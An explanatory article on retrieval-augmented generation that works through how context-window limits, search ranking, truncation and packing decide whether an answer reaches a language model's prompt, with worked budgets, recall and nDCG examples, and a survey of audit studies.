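# Context-window limits and search ranking in retrieval-augmented generation

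## How retrieved text reaches a language model's prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of text for material related to a question and copies some of it into the prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. The model then writes its answer from that material. This lets the model answer questions about things that its training data lacked, such as this week's news or a company's private files, and lets a person check the answer against the source.

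Language models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle at once, including instructions, retrieved text and its own output. The evidence budget is the share of the window that a system gives to retrieved text. Most collections are far larger than any evidence budget, so a RAG system has to leave nearly all of the collection out of the prompt, sometimes including the text that contains the answer.

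### One question in five steps

Suppose a user asks, "Who designed the bridge that replaced the Tay Bridge after the collapse of 1879?" The answer is William Henry Barlow. The system holds a hundred thousand web pages, and only one of them names Barlow as the designer, two thirds of the way through a long history of Scottish railways. For the model to answer from that page, the name has to get through five steps: search, rank, cut, pack and read.

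The search compares the question with an index of the whole collection and returns the candidates, which are all the results before any ranking or cutting. Keyword search scores a page by the words it shares with the question. Its standard formula is BM25, which gives a rare word such as "Tay" more weight than a common one such as "bridge". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. BM25 also penalizes long pages, because they contain more of any given word by chance. The adjustable parameter $k_1$ controls how quickly the effect of repetition levels off, and a second, $b$, controls the size of the length penalty.

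Embedding search matches pages to a question by meaning instead of shared words. A neural network converts every page into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does the same with the question when it arrives. Training pushes texts on the same subject towards similar vectors, and the search returns the pages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A page about "Barlow's new viaduct" can therefore match the Tay question without containing the word "bridge". In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested two such models with vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The network encodes each page separately from the question, and Yu, Ping and colleagues argued in *RankRAG* (2024) that this limits how well it can assess the page's relevance.

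The railway history can already be lost at the search stage. A search returns a fixed number of candidates and leaves out any page that scores below them. Embedding models also have input limits. When Meng and colleagues indexed whole pages, most of their neural search models processed only the first 512 tokens of each, so a name further down had no effect on the page's score.

A reranker then reorders the candidates. It is a slower, more accurate model that usually processes the question and a candidate together. Running it over a whole collection would take far too long, so it reorders only the top of the list, which was 10, 20 or 50 candidates in the experiments of Meng and colleagues. The resulting order determines which candidates the next step discards.

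In that step, the system discards results beyond a cut-off, which is a rank or token count. Yu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the search returns $N$ candidates and the model receives only the top $k$, with $k$ much smaller than $N$. A low $k$ misses relevant text, and a high one lets in irrelevant text that can mislead the model. Systems also shorten the pages themselves, most simply by truncation, which keeps the start of a text or list and discards the rest. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave their models the top five results of each search and truncated every page to its first 512 tokens. Pages in their collection average 7,846 tokens, so the model received about 7% of a typical one. Truncating the railway history this way would remove Barlow's name, even if the search ranked that history first.

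The main alternative is to split pages into passages, short pieces that the system indexes and retrieves separately. Meng and colleagues split the 100,195 pages of the same collection into 2,772,255 passages of at most 250 words, and began each passage with the page's title if it had one. The system can then rank the paragraph on Barlow by its own content, wherever it appeared on the page.

Packing is choosing and arranging the passages that fill the evidence budget. In the simplest version, the program joins the top passages in rank order until the budget runs out, and adds the question and the instructions. Near-duplicates waste space in the budget. Five accounts of the collapse that repeat one another, for example, take up room that could have gone to the one paragraph on the replacement.

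The reader is the language model that answers from the text in the prompt. Whether a correct answer is present in the text that the reader receives is a property worth checking on its own, under the name answer-in-context. Its presence does not guarantee a correct reply, because the prompt may also contain distractors, retrieved texts that resemble the question but do not help to answer it. An article about Thomas Bouch, who designed the bridge that fell, is a very good distractor for the Tay question. Nor does its absence guarantee a wrong reply, since the reader may have learned the fact in training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, found that their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved text contained the answer. (The questions came from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search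 queries.)

Many current systems repeat these steps. A search agent is a language model that runs several searches and reads the results before it answers. The results of each search usually stay in the context window, so all the searches in a run share the space available for retrieved text.

### Working out an evidence budget

One of the agents that Meng and colleagues tested ran on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with a window of 131,072 tokens. Dividing that by the average page length of 7,846 tokens gives 16.7, so the window holds about 16 full pages and nothing else. A working system needs room for other things. Meng and colleagues allowed the model up to 40,000 tokens of output; if instructions and question take another 2,000 (an assumed figure, though a plausible one), the evidence budget is

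$$131{,}072 - 40{,}000 - 2{,}000 = 89{,}072 \text{ tokens.}$$

How much text that buys depends on the unit.

| Unit of text | Tokens each | Number that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full page, average length | 7,846 | 11 |
| Page truncated to its first 512 tokens | 512 | 173 |
| Passage, average length | 280 | 318 |

A search agent that retrieves five full pages per search uses about 39,000 tokens each time, so the third search exceeds the budget. Five truncated pages take 2,560 tokens, which allows 34 searches. The gpt-oss-20b agent made between 27 and 32 searches per question on truncated pages, depending on the search method, so even truncated pages left little of the budget unused.

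These figures are approximate because models split text into tokens differently, and Meng and colleagues counted page lengths with the tokeniser of another model family, Qwen3. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 5,179 words per page, which works out at 0.66 words per token, towards the low end of Google's range. The average also doesn't show how long some pages are. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave Qwen3-32B every page that supported the answer, it answered 50 of the 830 questions wrongly because the pages together exceeded its context window.

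### Scoring a ranked list

Two measures describe how well a search or a reranker has ordered its results. Suppose that a collection holds four documents relevant to a question, and that a search returns this list of ten:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant? | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

The fourth relevant document is missing from the list. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first $k$ results. Here recall@5 is 2/4, or 0.5, and recall@10 is 3/4, or 0.75.

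Recall@k ignores the order within the first $k$. The other measure, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), rewards a list for placing relevant documents early. In its simplest form a relevant document at rank $r$ earns $1/\log_2(r+1)$ points: 1 at the top, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.30 at rank 9. The points of the first $k$ results, added up, then have to be divided by what a perfect list would earn. The toy list earns

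$$\frac{1}{\log_2 3}+\frac{1}{\log_2 6}+\frac{1}{\log_2 10} \approx 0.631+0.387+0.301 = 1.319.$$

A perfect list has the four relevant documents at ranks 1 to 4 and earns $1+0.631+0.5+0.431 = 2.562$, so nDCG@10 is $1.319/2.562$, about 0.51.

If a reranker moves the three relevant documents to the top three places, Recall@10 stays at 0.75 because the list contains the same documents, but nDCG@10 rises to 0.83. Recall@5 also rises, from 0.5 to 0.75, which is the gain that matters for a system that passes five results to its reader.

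Real lists can be much worse than the toy one. Chen and colleagues used each full question in their collection as a search query. The embedding model Qwen3-Embed-8B had a recall@5 of 14.5%, a recall@100 of 47.7% and a recall@1000 of 76.7%. Most of the relevant pages it found were therefore below the top five, and a thousand pages of average length come to 7.8 million tokens. BM25 did worse, with a recall@1000 of 13.7%, but that result is a poor guide to keyword search in general. Meng and colleagues found that BM25 outperformed Qwen3-Embed-8B on short passages with the keyword-style queries that search agents write.

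### The test collections

To compute recall, someone must mark which documents are relevant. BrowseComp-Plus, the collection behind the page lengths above, has 830 hard questions and a fixed set of 100,195 web pages. OpenAI's o3 model proposed supporting pages for each question, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them and looking for replacements for inadequate ones. Evidence documents contain the answer or support an intermediate step towards it, and those that contain the answer are also labelled gold. A question has 2.9 gold and 6.1 evidence documents on average. The collection also includes distractors, which Chen and colleagues gathered by searching the web for parts of the questions. A gold document need not contain the answer word for word. If the question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is "7", that person's publication list counts as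 gold even if the numeral doesn't appear on it. A program that checks answer-in-context by matching strings would miss such a document.

HotpotQA is an older and easier collection of "multi-hop" questions, which require a system to combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Chen and colleagues note that language models were already trained on much of Wikipedia, so a correct answer on HotpotQA is weaker evidence that retrieval worked.

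LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S test memory of conversations instead of web search. The questions in LoCoMo are about long chats between two people, spread over many sessions. The questions in LongMemEval-S, the smaller version of the LongMemEval test, are about a user's past sessions with an AI assistant, so the system retrieves pieces of old dialogue.

### Context windows in 2020 and now

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from the 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and retrieved from these by embedding search. Their reader was BART, a model that accepted at most 1,024 tokens, enough for perhaps seven such chunks and far too little for an average page from BrowseComp-Plus. Their design avoided the problem by never putting the chunks in one prompt. BART received the question $x$ with one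 chunk $z$ at a time, and the system added up the probabilities of an answer $y$ over the top $k$ chunks, weighting each by its search score:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z).$$

Packing, in the present sense, became a problem once windows were long enough for systems to put all the passages into one prompt.

Windows have since grown about a thousandfold. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four of its latest models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 up to Claude Fable 5.2, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a window of up to one million tokens. In *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reported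 that Google's stronger Gemini 4 Argon has a window of the same size, shared by input, output and the model's intermediate reasoning.

A product may offer a smaller context window than its model supports. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Haiku 5.5 has its full million-token window in ordinary chat but 500,000 tokens in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic application. On the same page, Anthropic recommends the "projects" feature for larger amounts of material because it uses RAG to load only the relevant parts.

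A bigger context window can make selection unnecessary only if all the text fits in it. GPT-6 Astra accepts 922,000 input tokens, enough for about 117 average pages from BrowseComp-Plus. The whole collection is roughly 786 million tokens, and it is tiny compared with the web.

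## Measuring where the answer is lost

A wrong reply looks the same whichever step caused it. Suppose the model names Thomas Bouch instead of William Barlow as the designer of the second Tay Bridge. The collection may lack the railway history, the search may have ranked it 60th, or truncation may have removed the paragraph on Barlow. The paragraph may also have reached the prompt intact, and the model failed to use it. Each fault needs a different fix. For example, a better reranker can't help if the system never stored the page. An audit using questions with known answers can distinguish these cases.

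### Counting survivors at each step

For every test question, the auditor checks for the answer in the collection, the candidates, the results above the cut-off, the final prompt and the reply. The counts below are invented and assume a test of 1,000 questions.

| Answer present in | Questions | Lost since the previous check | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Candidates | 880 | 70 | 93% |
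| Results above the cut-off | 640 | 240 | 73% |
| Final prompt | 560 | 80 | 88% |
| Reply | 480 | 80 | 86% |

Ranking causes the most failures here, 240 of the 520. Perfect ranking would not recover all 240, because packing and reading would still lose answers. If those two steps kept their present survival rates, 880 answers above the cut-off would yield 880 × 480/640 = 660 correct replies, a gain of 180. The same calculation gives a gain of 80 for perfect reading, 69 for perfect packing and 38 for perfect search. Even these gains are probably optimistic, since questions on which ranking fails may also be hard for the reader.

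A correct reply should count in the last row only if the answer was in the prompt, because models can also answer from their training, as the 11.8% reported by Lewis and colleagues shows. If the reader in the example got 50 of the other 440 questions right this way, the system would score 530 out of 1,000. Dividing 530 by 560 would then give the reader an accuracy of 95% instead of 86%.

For the audit, the system must save its list of results at each step and the exact text of the prompt. Document identifiers are safer than answer text for the early checks, because some answers appear in many unrelated passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) lists "South", "5,000" and "VH1" as examples. Once documents are truncated, the identifier is not enough, because a document can keep its identifier but lose the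 answer. The railway history, for example, no longer contains Barlow's name when it is cut to 512 tokens.

The first check should also cover the index, since a stored document can be unsearchable. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, describes one way this happens in PostgreSQL. If the vector extension is missing when the system creates its tables, documents save normally but every later embedding search returns nothing. Splitting documents can also lose answers. Muthyam's program cut paragraphs into chunks and deleted leftovers of about 20 tokens or fewer. Before any search took place, 23 of 500 questions had lost their answer with 80-token chunks, compared with 3 with 140-token chunks.

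Muthyam's figures can be used to count the questions lost at each step. The 500 questions came from SQuAD, a standard reading test, with 20,958 paragraphs to search. In the best run, the system used 120-token chunks, took the top three and packed them into a budget of 452 tokens. Splitting left the answer intact for 491 questions, the search found the right paragraph for 395, the prompt contained the answer for 383, and the reply matched it exactly for 248. Reading lost the most questions, 135, followed by search with 96. Packing lost only 12. The reader was FLAN-T5-base, a small and fairly old Google model, so the size of the reading loss is weak evidence about current systems.

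With five chunks instead of three, the prompt contained the answer for 409 questions, but exact matches fell from 248 to 98. Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the reader or that truncation interfered. Truncation seems more likely, because with 140-token chunks the score rose from 26.0% for four results to 45.4% for five, and an overloaded reader should not improve when it gets more text. The reader truncated its input at 512 tokens, and the question came after the retrieved text, so a prompt over the limit would lose the question first. The fourth check therefore belongs after the final truncation, on the text that the model processes.

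### Matching the counts to types of failure

Engineers often describe these losses using the seven types of failure listed in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024). Barnett and colleagues drew the list from three systems they built: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students, and a biomedical question-answering system tested on 1,000 questions.

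"Missing content" means that the collection lacks the answer, as it does for 50 questions in the invented example. "Missed the top ranked documents" means that the collection has the answer, but the document containing it ranks too low for the system to return. "Not in context" means that the system retrieved the document but left it out of the prompt, as with the 80 questions lost in packing. In the remaining four types, the model fails to extract the answer, ignores the requested format, answers too broadly or too narrowly, or gives only part of the answer.

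"Missed the top ranked" covers two rows of the audit, the 70 questions lost in search and the 240 lost at the cut-off. They are worth separating because a reranker can move up an answer at rank 60 of the candidates, but it can't recover one that the search never returned. "Missed the top ranked" can also overlap with "not in context", because when a system fills the context in rank order, ranking too low and not fitting are the same event.

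Errors on questions that need several documents are also harder to attribute, because a step can lose only some of the evidence. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool that assigns each wrong answer one main failure type, sets its threshold for retrieved evidence at 70% instead of 100%, because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) attributes an error to the reader if more than half of the relevant chunks reached it, and to the reranker if it removed any relevant chunk that the search had found. If the reranker drops one of four relevant chunks, passes the other three to the reader, and the answer is wrong, both rules apply. The attribution then depends on which rule is checked first, so two teams can publish different breakdowns of the same errors.

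Search agents are even harder to audit, because a bad early search changes what the agent looks for next, and a later search sometimes makes up for the error. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted a fault at a known step, let the agent continue, and tested whether several diagnostic methods could locate the fault. On three-step questions, a method based on evidence coverage located 91% of the faults planted at the first step and none of those at the second or third. Because it attributed 96% of all failures to the first step, the 91% is little evidence that it can locate faults. A language-model judge and a method that repairs one step at a time each found between 25% and 48% of the later faults. The stage counts therefore show that an agent is missing evidence, but they are weak grounds for saying which search went wrong.

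### Checking whether the prompt contains the answer

The fourth check is the hardest to automate. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) defines answer-in-context precisely. The program first normalises the prompt and the list of accepted answers so trivial differences in spelling don't matter. The exact score is 1 if any accepted answer appears as an unbroken run of tokens in the retrieved text of the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

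Long, free-form answers almost never appear word for word, so Bala adds a graded score. For each accepted answer $a$, the program slides a window $w$, twice as long as the answer, along the retrieved text. It then takes the best match:

$$\text{graded score} = \max_{a}\,\max_{w}\;\frac{\text{number of tokens of } a \text{ found in } w}{\text{number of tokens in } a}.$$

If the accepted answer is "William Henry Barlow" and the prompt contains "Barlow, William Henry", the exact score is 0 and the graded score is 1. "William H. Barlow" would get a graded score of two thirds.

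String matching makes errors in both directions. An article on St Pancras station that names William Henry Barlow as the engineer of its train shed passes the exact check but doesn't help answer the Tay question. In one run, Muthyam replaced some of the search results with random chunks. The search returned the right paragraph for 59.2% of questions, but the answer string appeared in the prompt for 60.8%, so at least some of the matches must have come from the wrong text.

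The opposite error is to miss evidence that is worded differently from the answer, like the publication list that supports the answer "7". Tools that shorten text make this problem much worse, as *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) found on LongMemEval. It counted evidence as kept only if a complete turn of the conversation survived word for word. By that test, Provence, which deletes sentences unrelated to the question, kept 3.6% of the evidence, and LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens, kept none. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, the reader model still answered 66.6% of questions correctly from Provence's text and 43.0% from LLMLingua-2's, compared with 10.3% with no text, so much of the evidence must have survived in some form.

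Another approach is to ask a language model whether the prompt contains enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory contained room 404, after which the "Page Not Found" error code is supposedly named. A text that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is insufficient, even though it is on the right subject.

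Joren and colleagues compared both kinds of check with human labels on 115 deliberately difficult examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the labels 93.0% of the time, while a string search for the reference answer matched them 80.9% of the time. The published rates imply that people had judged 62 of the contexts sufficient. The string search missed 15 of these and wrongly accepted 7 insufficient ones, while Gemini made 4 errors of each kind.

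Unlike answer-in-context, a sufficiency check needs no reference answer, so an operator can run it on live questions, though it requires an extra model call. But a context can be sufficient for a wrong answer. A page that credits the second Tay Bridge to Bouch would pass because it names a plausible designer, whereas answer-in-context would correctly score it 0. For an audit with known answers, string matching is a first pass that takes little compute, and a model can then judge the cases where the string is absent or suspiciously short.

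Neither check sets an upper limit on accuracy. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. The models could probably answer most of these without any context. Other questions had only two possible answers, or came with context that supplied the one fact the model lacked. Insufficient context can also make wrong answers more common. According to Rashtchian and Juan, the smaller model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. When the answer is lost before it reaches the prompt, the text that takes its place may therefore lead the model to give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know".

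### How well answer-in-context predicts correct replies

Bala's main experiment used 500 questions from HotpotQA, a budget of 160 tokens and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, as the reader. Bala scored each reply by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. Bala pooled 10,500 results, each for one question under one packing method and one random seed.

In 7,739 of these, all the gold documents were among the top five search results, so Recall@5 was perfect. Packing still dropped the answer in 27% of them. When the answer was dropped, the mean F1 was 0.20 and 11% of replies were exactly correct, compared with 0.61 and 50% when it was kept, a difference that Recall@5 doesn't reflect.

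The 27% is an average over several packing methods, some of which do better than simply filling the budget in rank order. It also somewhat overstates the packing loss, because the exact check counts an answer as dropped when the prompt states it in other words. Bala notes that this happened in a minority of the cases but doesn't give a corrected figure.

Bala compared the two measures across all the results by calculating how much of the variation in F1 each explains. On HotpotQA, recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of it ($R^2 = 0.085$). Adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%. Bala repeated the analysis on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two other multi-hop tests.

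| Test | Correlation between answer-in-context and recall@5 | Added $R^2$ over recall | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| MuSiQue | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.31 |

The graded score did about as well as the exact score on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and better on tests with longer answers. On CovidQA, its correlation with F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.39 for the exact score. On ExpertQA, no answer ever appeared word for word, so the exact score was useless, while the graded score had a correlation of 0.32.

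Bala's figures rule out the objection that answer-in-context is nearly the same thing as correctness. Half of the replies were not exactly right even with the answer in the prompt, and 11% were exactly right without it. The two do go together, since the reader will usually fail if a question asks for a name that isn't in the prompt. I think a weaker objection applies to any such measure, which is that one taken a step closer to the reply should predict the reply better, whatever it measures.

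String matching also introduces bias. If the accepted answer is "United Kingdom" but the source uses "Britain", both the prompt and a reader that replies "Britain" score 0. This shared error brings the two scores closer together. Scoring the replies with a model instead of by word overlap would remove it.

Bala also changed the prompt to test whether accuracy would change with it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a different packing method raised the share of gold documents in the prompt by 5.4 percentage points, while answer-in-context (down 0.7 points) and F1 (down 0.008, with an interval from −0.027 to +0.012) barely changed. The extra documents mostly held intermediate facts, and the document with the answer was usually in the prompt already. This fits the claim that accuracy depends on whether the answer survives in the prompt, but the support is limited because both measures barely changed. A compression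 tool that destroyed the wording of answers lowered both answer-in-context and accuracy. That result is more informative, although such a tool also damages the surrounding text.

The measure's closeness to correctness is not a problem for an audit, which only needs it to separate answers lost before the reader from answers lost by the reader, and it does that. However, the 27% is no guide to how much a system with a large context window loses, because Bala tried budgets only up to 224 tokens and readers only up to 32 billion parameters. A budget of 160 tokens is roughly one paragraph, less than a five-hundredth of the 89,072 tokens worked out earlier for a gpt-oss-20b agent.

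### The 22.5% survival figure from SmartSearch

Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026) report a much larger loss in *SmartSearch*, where they retrieved passages from long conversations. On LoCoMo, their search found 98.6% of the gold evidence, but without good ranking only 22.5% remained after the results were cut to fit the token budget. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the cut removes more than three quarters of the gold evidence the search finds.

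The recall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the keyword search returned an average of 431 of a conversation's 601 passages, or 72%. A random selection of that size would have a recall of 72% on average.

The list was also in almost no useful order. On LoCoMo, the first gold passage had a mean rank of 195 among 431 candidates. In a random order, its expected rank would be 216 with one gold passage and 144 with two. LoCoMo questions average about 1.5 gold passages, so 195 is close to chance. LongMemEval-S shows the same pattern, with a mean rank of 47 among 120 candidates, where chance would give 60 with one gold passage and 40 with two. After reranking, the mean rank fell to 8 on LoCoMo and 2 on LongMemEval-S.

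The system's default budget of 2,000 words holds about 62 passages. Keeping 62 of the 431 passages at random would preserve 14% of the evidence, so a survival rate of 22.5% is only a little better than chance. This rate measures how much evidence survives when a system cuts a nearly unranked list.

The 22.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy reported in the same paper. Without a reranker, the system answered 76.8% of LoCoMo questions correctly, almost the same as the 77.1% for a reader that received the whole conversation. If the evidence survived for 22.5% of questions and the reader got all of those right, it would still have had to answer 70% of the remaining questions correctly without the marked evidence. That is implausible, because a language model generated the LoCoMo conversations and their details are not general knowledge.

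Derehag and colleagues don't reconcile the two numbers. The 76.8% run may have used a better ranking than the one that produced the 22.5%, since the pipeline gives names more weight than other words. Unmarked passages may repeat the same facts, and the grading model may have been lenient. Whatever the explanation, 22.5% can't be the usual loss in a working system, even one without a reranker.

Derehag and colleagues' finished system, which includes reranking, got 125 of 1,540 questions wrong, and they sorted these errors by cause. In 59%, the evidence was in the prompt but the reader failed to use it. In 24%, the evidence ranked below the cutoff, in 12% the search missed it, and in 5% the conversation didn't contain it. Ranking and the cutoff therefore accounted for about 30 errors, or 2% of all questions.

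### Losses at budgets of thousands of tokens

Few studies measure survival at the budgets that current systems use. The table combines results from Derehag and colleagues, at a budget of 2,000 words, and Pardawala and colleagues, at 32,000 tokens. BABILong hides simple facts about named people in the text of books, and NoLiMa hides a sentence that shares few words with the question.

| Test | Budget in tokens | Ranking method | Evidence kept |
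|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 3,000 | reranker | 95.8% |
| LongMemEval-S | about 2,400 | reranker | 92.8% |
| LongMemEval-S | 32,000 | embedding search | 96.7% |
| BABILong | 32,000 | BM25 | 83.8% |
| BABILong | 32,000 | embedding search | 32.9% |
| NoLiMa | 32,000 | BM25 | 26.4% |
| NoLiMa | 32,000 | embedding search | 64.1% |

With a budget of 32,000 tokens, losses range from 3% to 74%, depending on how well the ranking method suits the question. BM25 does well when the question and the evidence share names, but badly when they share few words. On LongMemEval-S, a reranked list kept nearly as much of the evidence in 2,400 tokens as embedding search did in 32,000. This comparison is rough because the two studies define evidence slightly differently.

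A larger budget helps most where the ranking is poor. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raised the survival rate for embedding search from 64.1% to 90.8% on NoLiMa, but only from 96.7% to 99.3% on LongMemEval-S. The gain on NoLiMa didn't lead to more correct answers. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning switched off, answered 4.6% of the questions correctly at the smaller budget and 2.6% at the larger one. An audit would attribute nearly all of the loss at the larger budget to the reader.

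Large losses also occur in code search, but the total budget has little to do with them. In *VITAL-RAG*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 16,490 programming tasks, in each of which the model needed a labelled piece of code from elsewhere in the project. That piece was among the top five results for 64.16% of tasks but appeared in full in the 4,096-token input for only 39.59%, so the system lost 38% of the evidence it had found and selected.

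However, the input averaged 2,720 tokens, which did not fill the total budget. The system also limited each piece of code to 1,024 tokens. Doubling the total budget to 8,000 tokens raised survival only to about 41%. When Lu and colleagues kept the same five results but chose which lines of each to show based on the task, survival was 63.67% with an average input of 1,751 tokens.

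## Cutting long pages to fit

An average page from BrowseComp-Plus takes up nearly a tenth of the 89,072-token evidence budget calculated earlier, so a system that reads more than a few pages has to shorten them. It can keep only the opening of each page, index the page as separate passages, or let the model fetch one named section or open the whole page.

In a hypothetical page of 8,000 tokens, the answer is at token 3,000. Splitting the page into passages of 280 tokens, the average length in the collection that Meng and colleagues built, would produce about 29 pieces, with the answer in the eleventh. The answer is in a section of 1,200 tokens, and a list of the page's headings takes 150 tokens (both figures are assumed).

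| Choice | Tokens spent on this page | Does the answer reach the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first 512 tokens | 512 | No |
| Index as passages | 280 | Yes, if the eleventh passage ranks above the cut-off |
| Fetch a named section | 1,350 | Yes, if the model picks the right heading |
| Open the whole page after a 512-token preview | 8,512 | Yes, if the model decides to open it |

Keeping a longer opening would work here only from about 3,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the section. Retrieving passages, sections or whole pages instead of truncating can also deliver the answer. With passages, the ranking has to put the eleventh piece ahead of competing text from every other page. With sections or whole pages, the model has to choose what to read from a heading or a preview. The budget has room for 65 sections or ten whole pages of this size, so a wrong choice wastes much more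 of it when the model reads whole pages.

### Three limits on length

The prompt is only one of the places where length can hide an answer. The index may cover only part of a page, and the model that ranks the results may read only part of it, often the first 512 tokens. (In embedding search these amount to the same thing, since the index entry is a vector of whatever the embedding model read.)

In Meng and colleagues' whole-page experiments, BM25 indexed every word, Qwen3-Embed-8B read the first 4,096 tokens of each page, and the other neural models read the first 512. Whichever method found a page, the prompt included only its first 512 tokens. A page could therefore rank at the top of the BM25 or Qwen3-Embed-8B results because of an answer at token 3,000 that was missing from the prompt.

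A reranker that reads only the first 512 tokens of each page can demote a page that BM25 found through a sentence much further down. Raising one limit may have no effect if another is still too low. For example, allowing 4,000 tokens of each page in the prompt doesn't help if the index covers only the first 512 and the page's opening looks unrelated to the question. A simple check is to plant a distinctive sentence at several depths in a test page, search for it, and see whether it appears in the prompt.

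### How often the opening is enough

Chen and colleagues truncated pages to save tokens and found that, for 86.5% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, at least one gold document still contained the answer within its first 512 tokens. This share is high given that the cut removes 93% of an average page, but many pages are shorter than average, and web pages presumably tend to state their main facts early.

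It is also a best case, because the search has to return the particular gold document that kept its answer. Suppose that every question had 2.9 gold documents, the average, and that each kept the answer independently with probability $p$. Then

$$1-(1-p)^{2.9} = 0.865, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.50.$$

On these assumptions, a single gold document keeps its answer about half the time. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the number of gold documents varies and pages on the same subject tend to be similar. However, the 86.5% figure does not cover intermediate facts. Truncation can remove these from the other evidence documents that a multi-step question needs.

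Chen and colleagues also gave two models a tool for reading any page in full. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. It opened 1.85 pages per question, which at average lengths would have raised its retrieved text from about 22,000 to 40,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B improved only from 10.4% to 11.7%, but it opened a page for roughly one question in four, so its result is weak evidence of how much full pages could have helped it. Both models are from 2025, so these results don't show how well current models choose which pages to open.

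Truncation was not GPT-4.1's main difficulty. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and supplied every evidence document in full, the model answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of the gap between 43.6% and 93.5% probably comes from pages it never found or never opened.

### Passages against whole pages

In February 2026 Meng and colleagues compared passages with pages, using the same questions and the same agents. Every search returned either five passages or the first 512 tokens of each of five pages. In some runs the agent could also open full pages. An agent scored zero on a question if it reached its context or output limit before answering. The completion rate is the share of questions the agent answered before reaching either limit.

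The table gives the gpt-oss-20b agent's accuracy, with its completion rate in brackets, both in percent. Qwen3-Embed-8B and RepLLaMA store one vector per text. ColBERTv2 stores one per token, and SPLADE-v3 stores a weighted list of vocabulary words.

| Search method | Passages | Passages, full pages on request | Truncated pages | Truncated pages, full pages on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 (96.8) | 54.2 (87.7) | 25.9 (80.5) | 30.1 (74.6) |
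| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6 (98.0) | 51.0 (89.5) | 47.6 (82.4) | 52.9 (82.9) |
| ColBERTv2 | 52.1 (97.8) | not reported | 48.1 (85.5) | 53.8 (83.5) |
| RepLLaMA | 40.6 (96.1) | 36.9 (86.8) | 36.3 (78.6) | 39.9 (81.6) |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 41.7 (96.3) | 40.4 (85.3) | 42.1 (82.1) | 45.5 (82.3) |

Passages beat truncated pages with every search method except Qwen3-Embed-8B. Meng and colleagues attribute the exception to that model's training on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, which may make it poorly suited to short passages. The difference was only about three questions out of 830 with gpt-oss-20b and 1.7 percentage points with the other agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

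Much of the advantage of passages seems to come from the space they save. With SPLADE-v3, the gpt-oss-20b agent ran 33 searches per question on passages and 29 on truncated pages, yet the passages came to about 46,000 tokens and the truncated pages to 74,000. The agent hit a limit on 2% of questions with passages and 18% with truncated pages. Among the questions it finished, accuracy was higher with truncated pages, at 58% against 53%. The unfinished questions were probably the hard ones, so this doesn't show that truncated pages are better. But it does suggest that passages helped the agent more by making it run out of room less often than by giving it better text.

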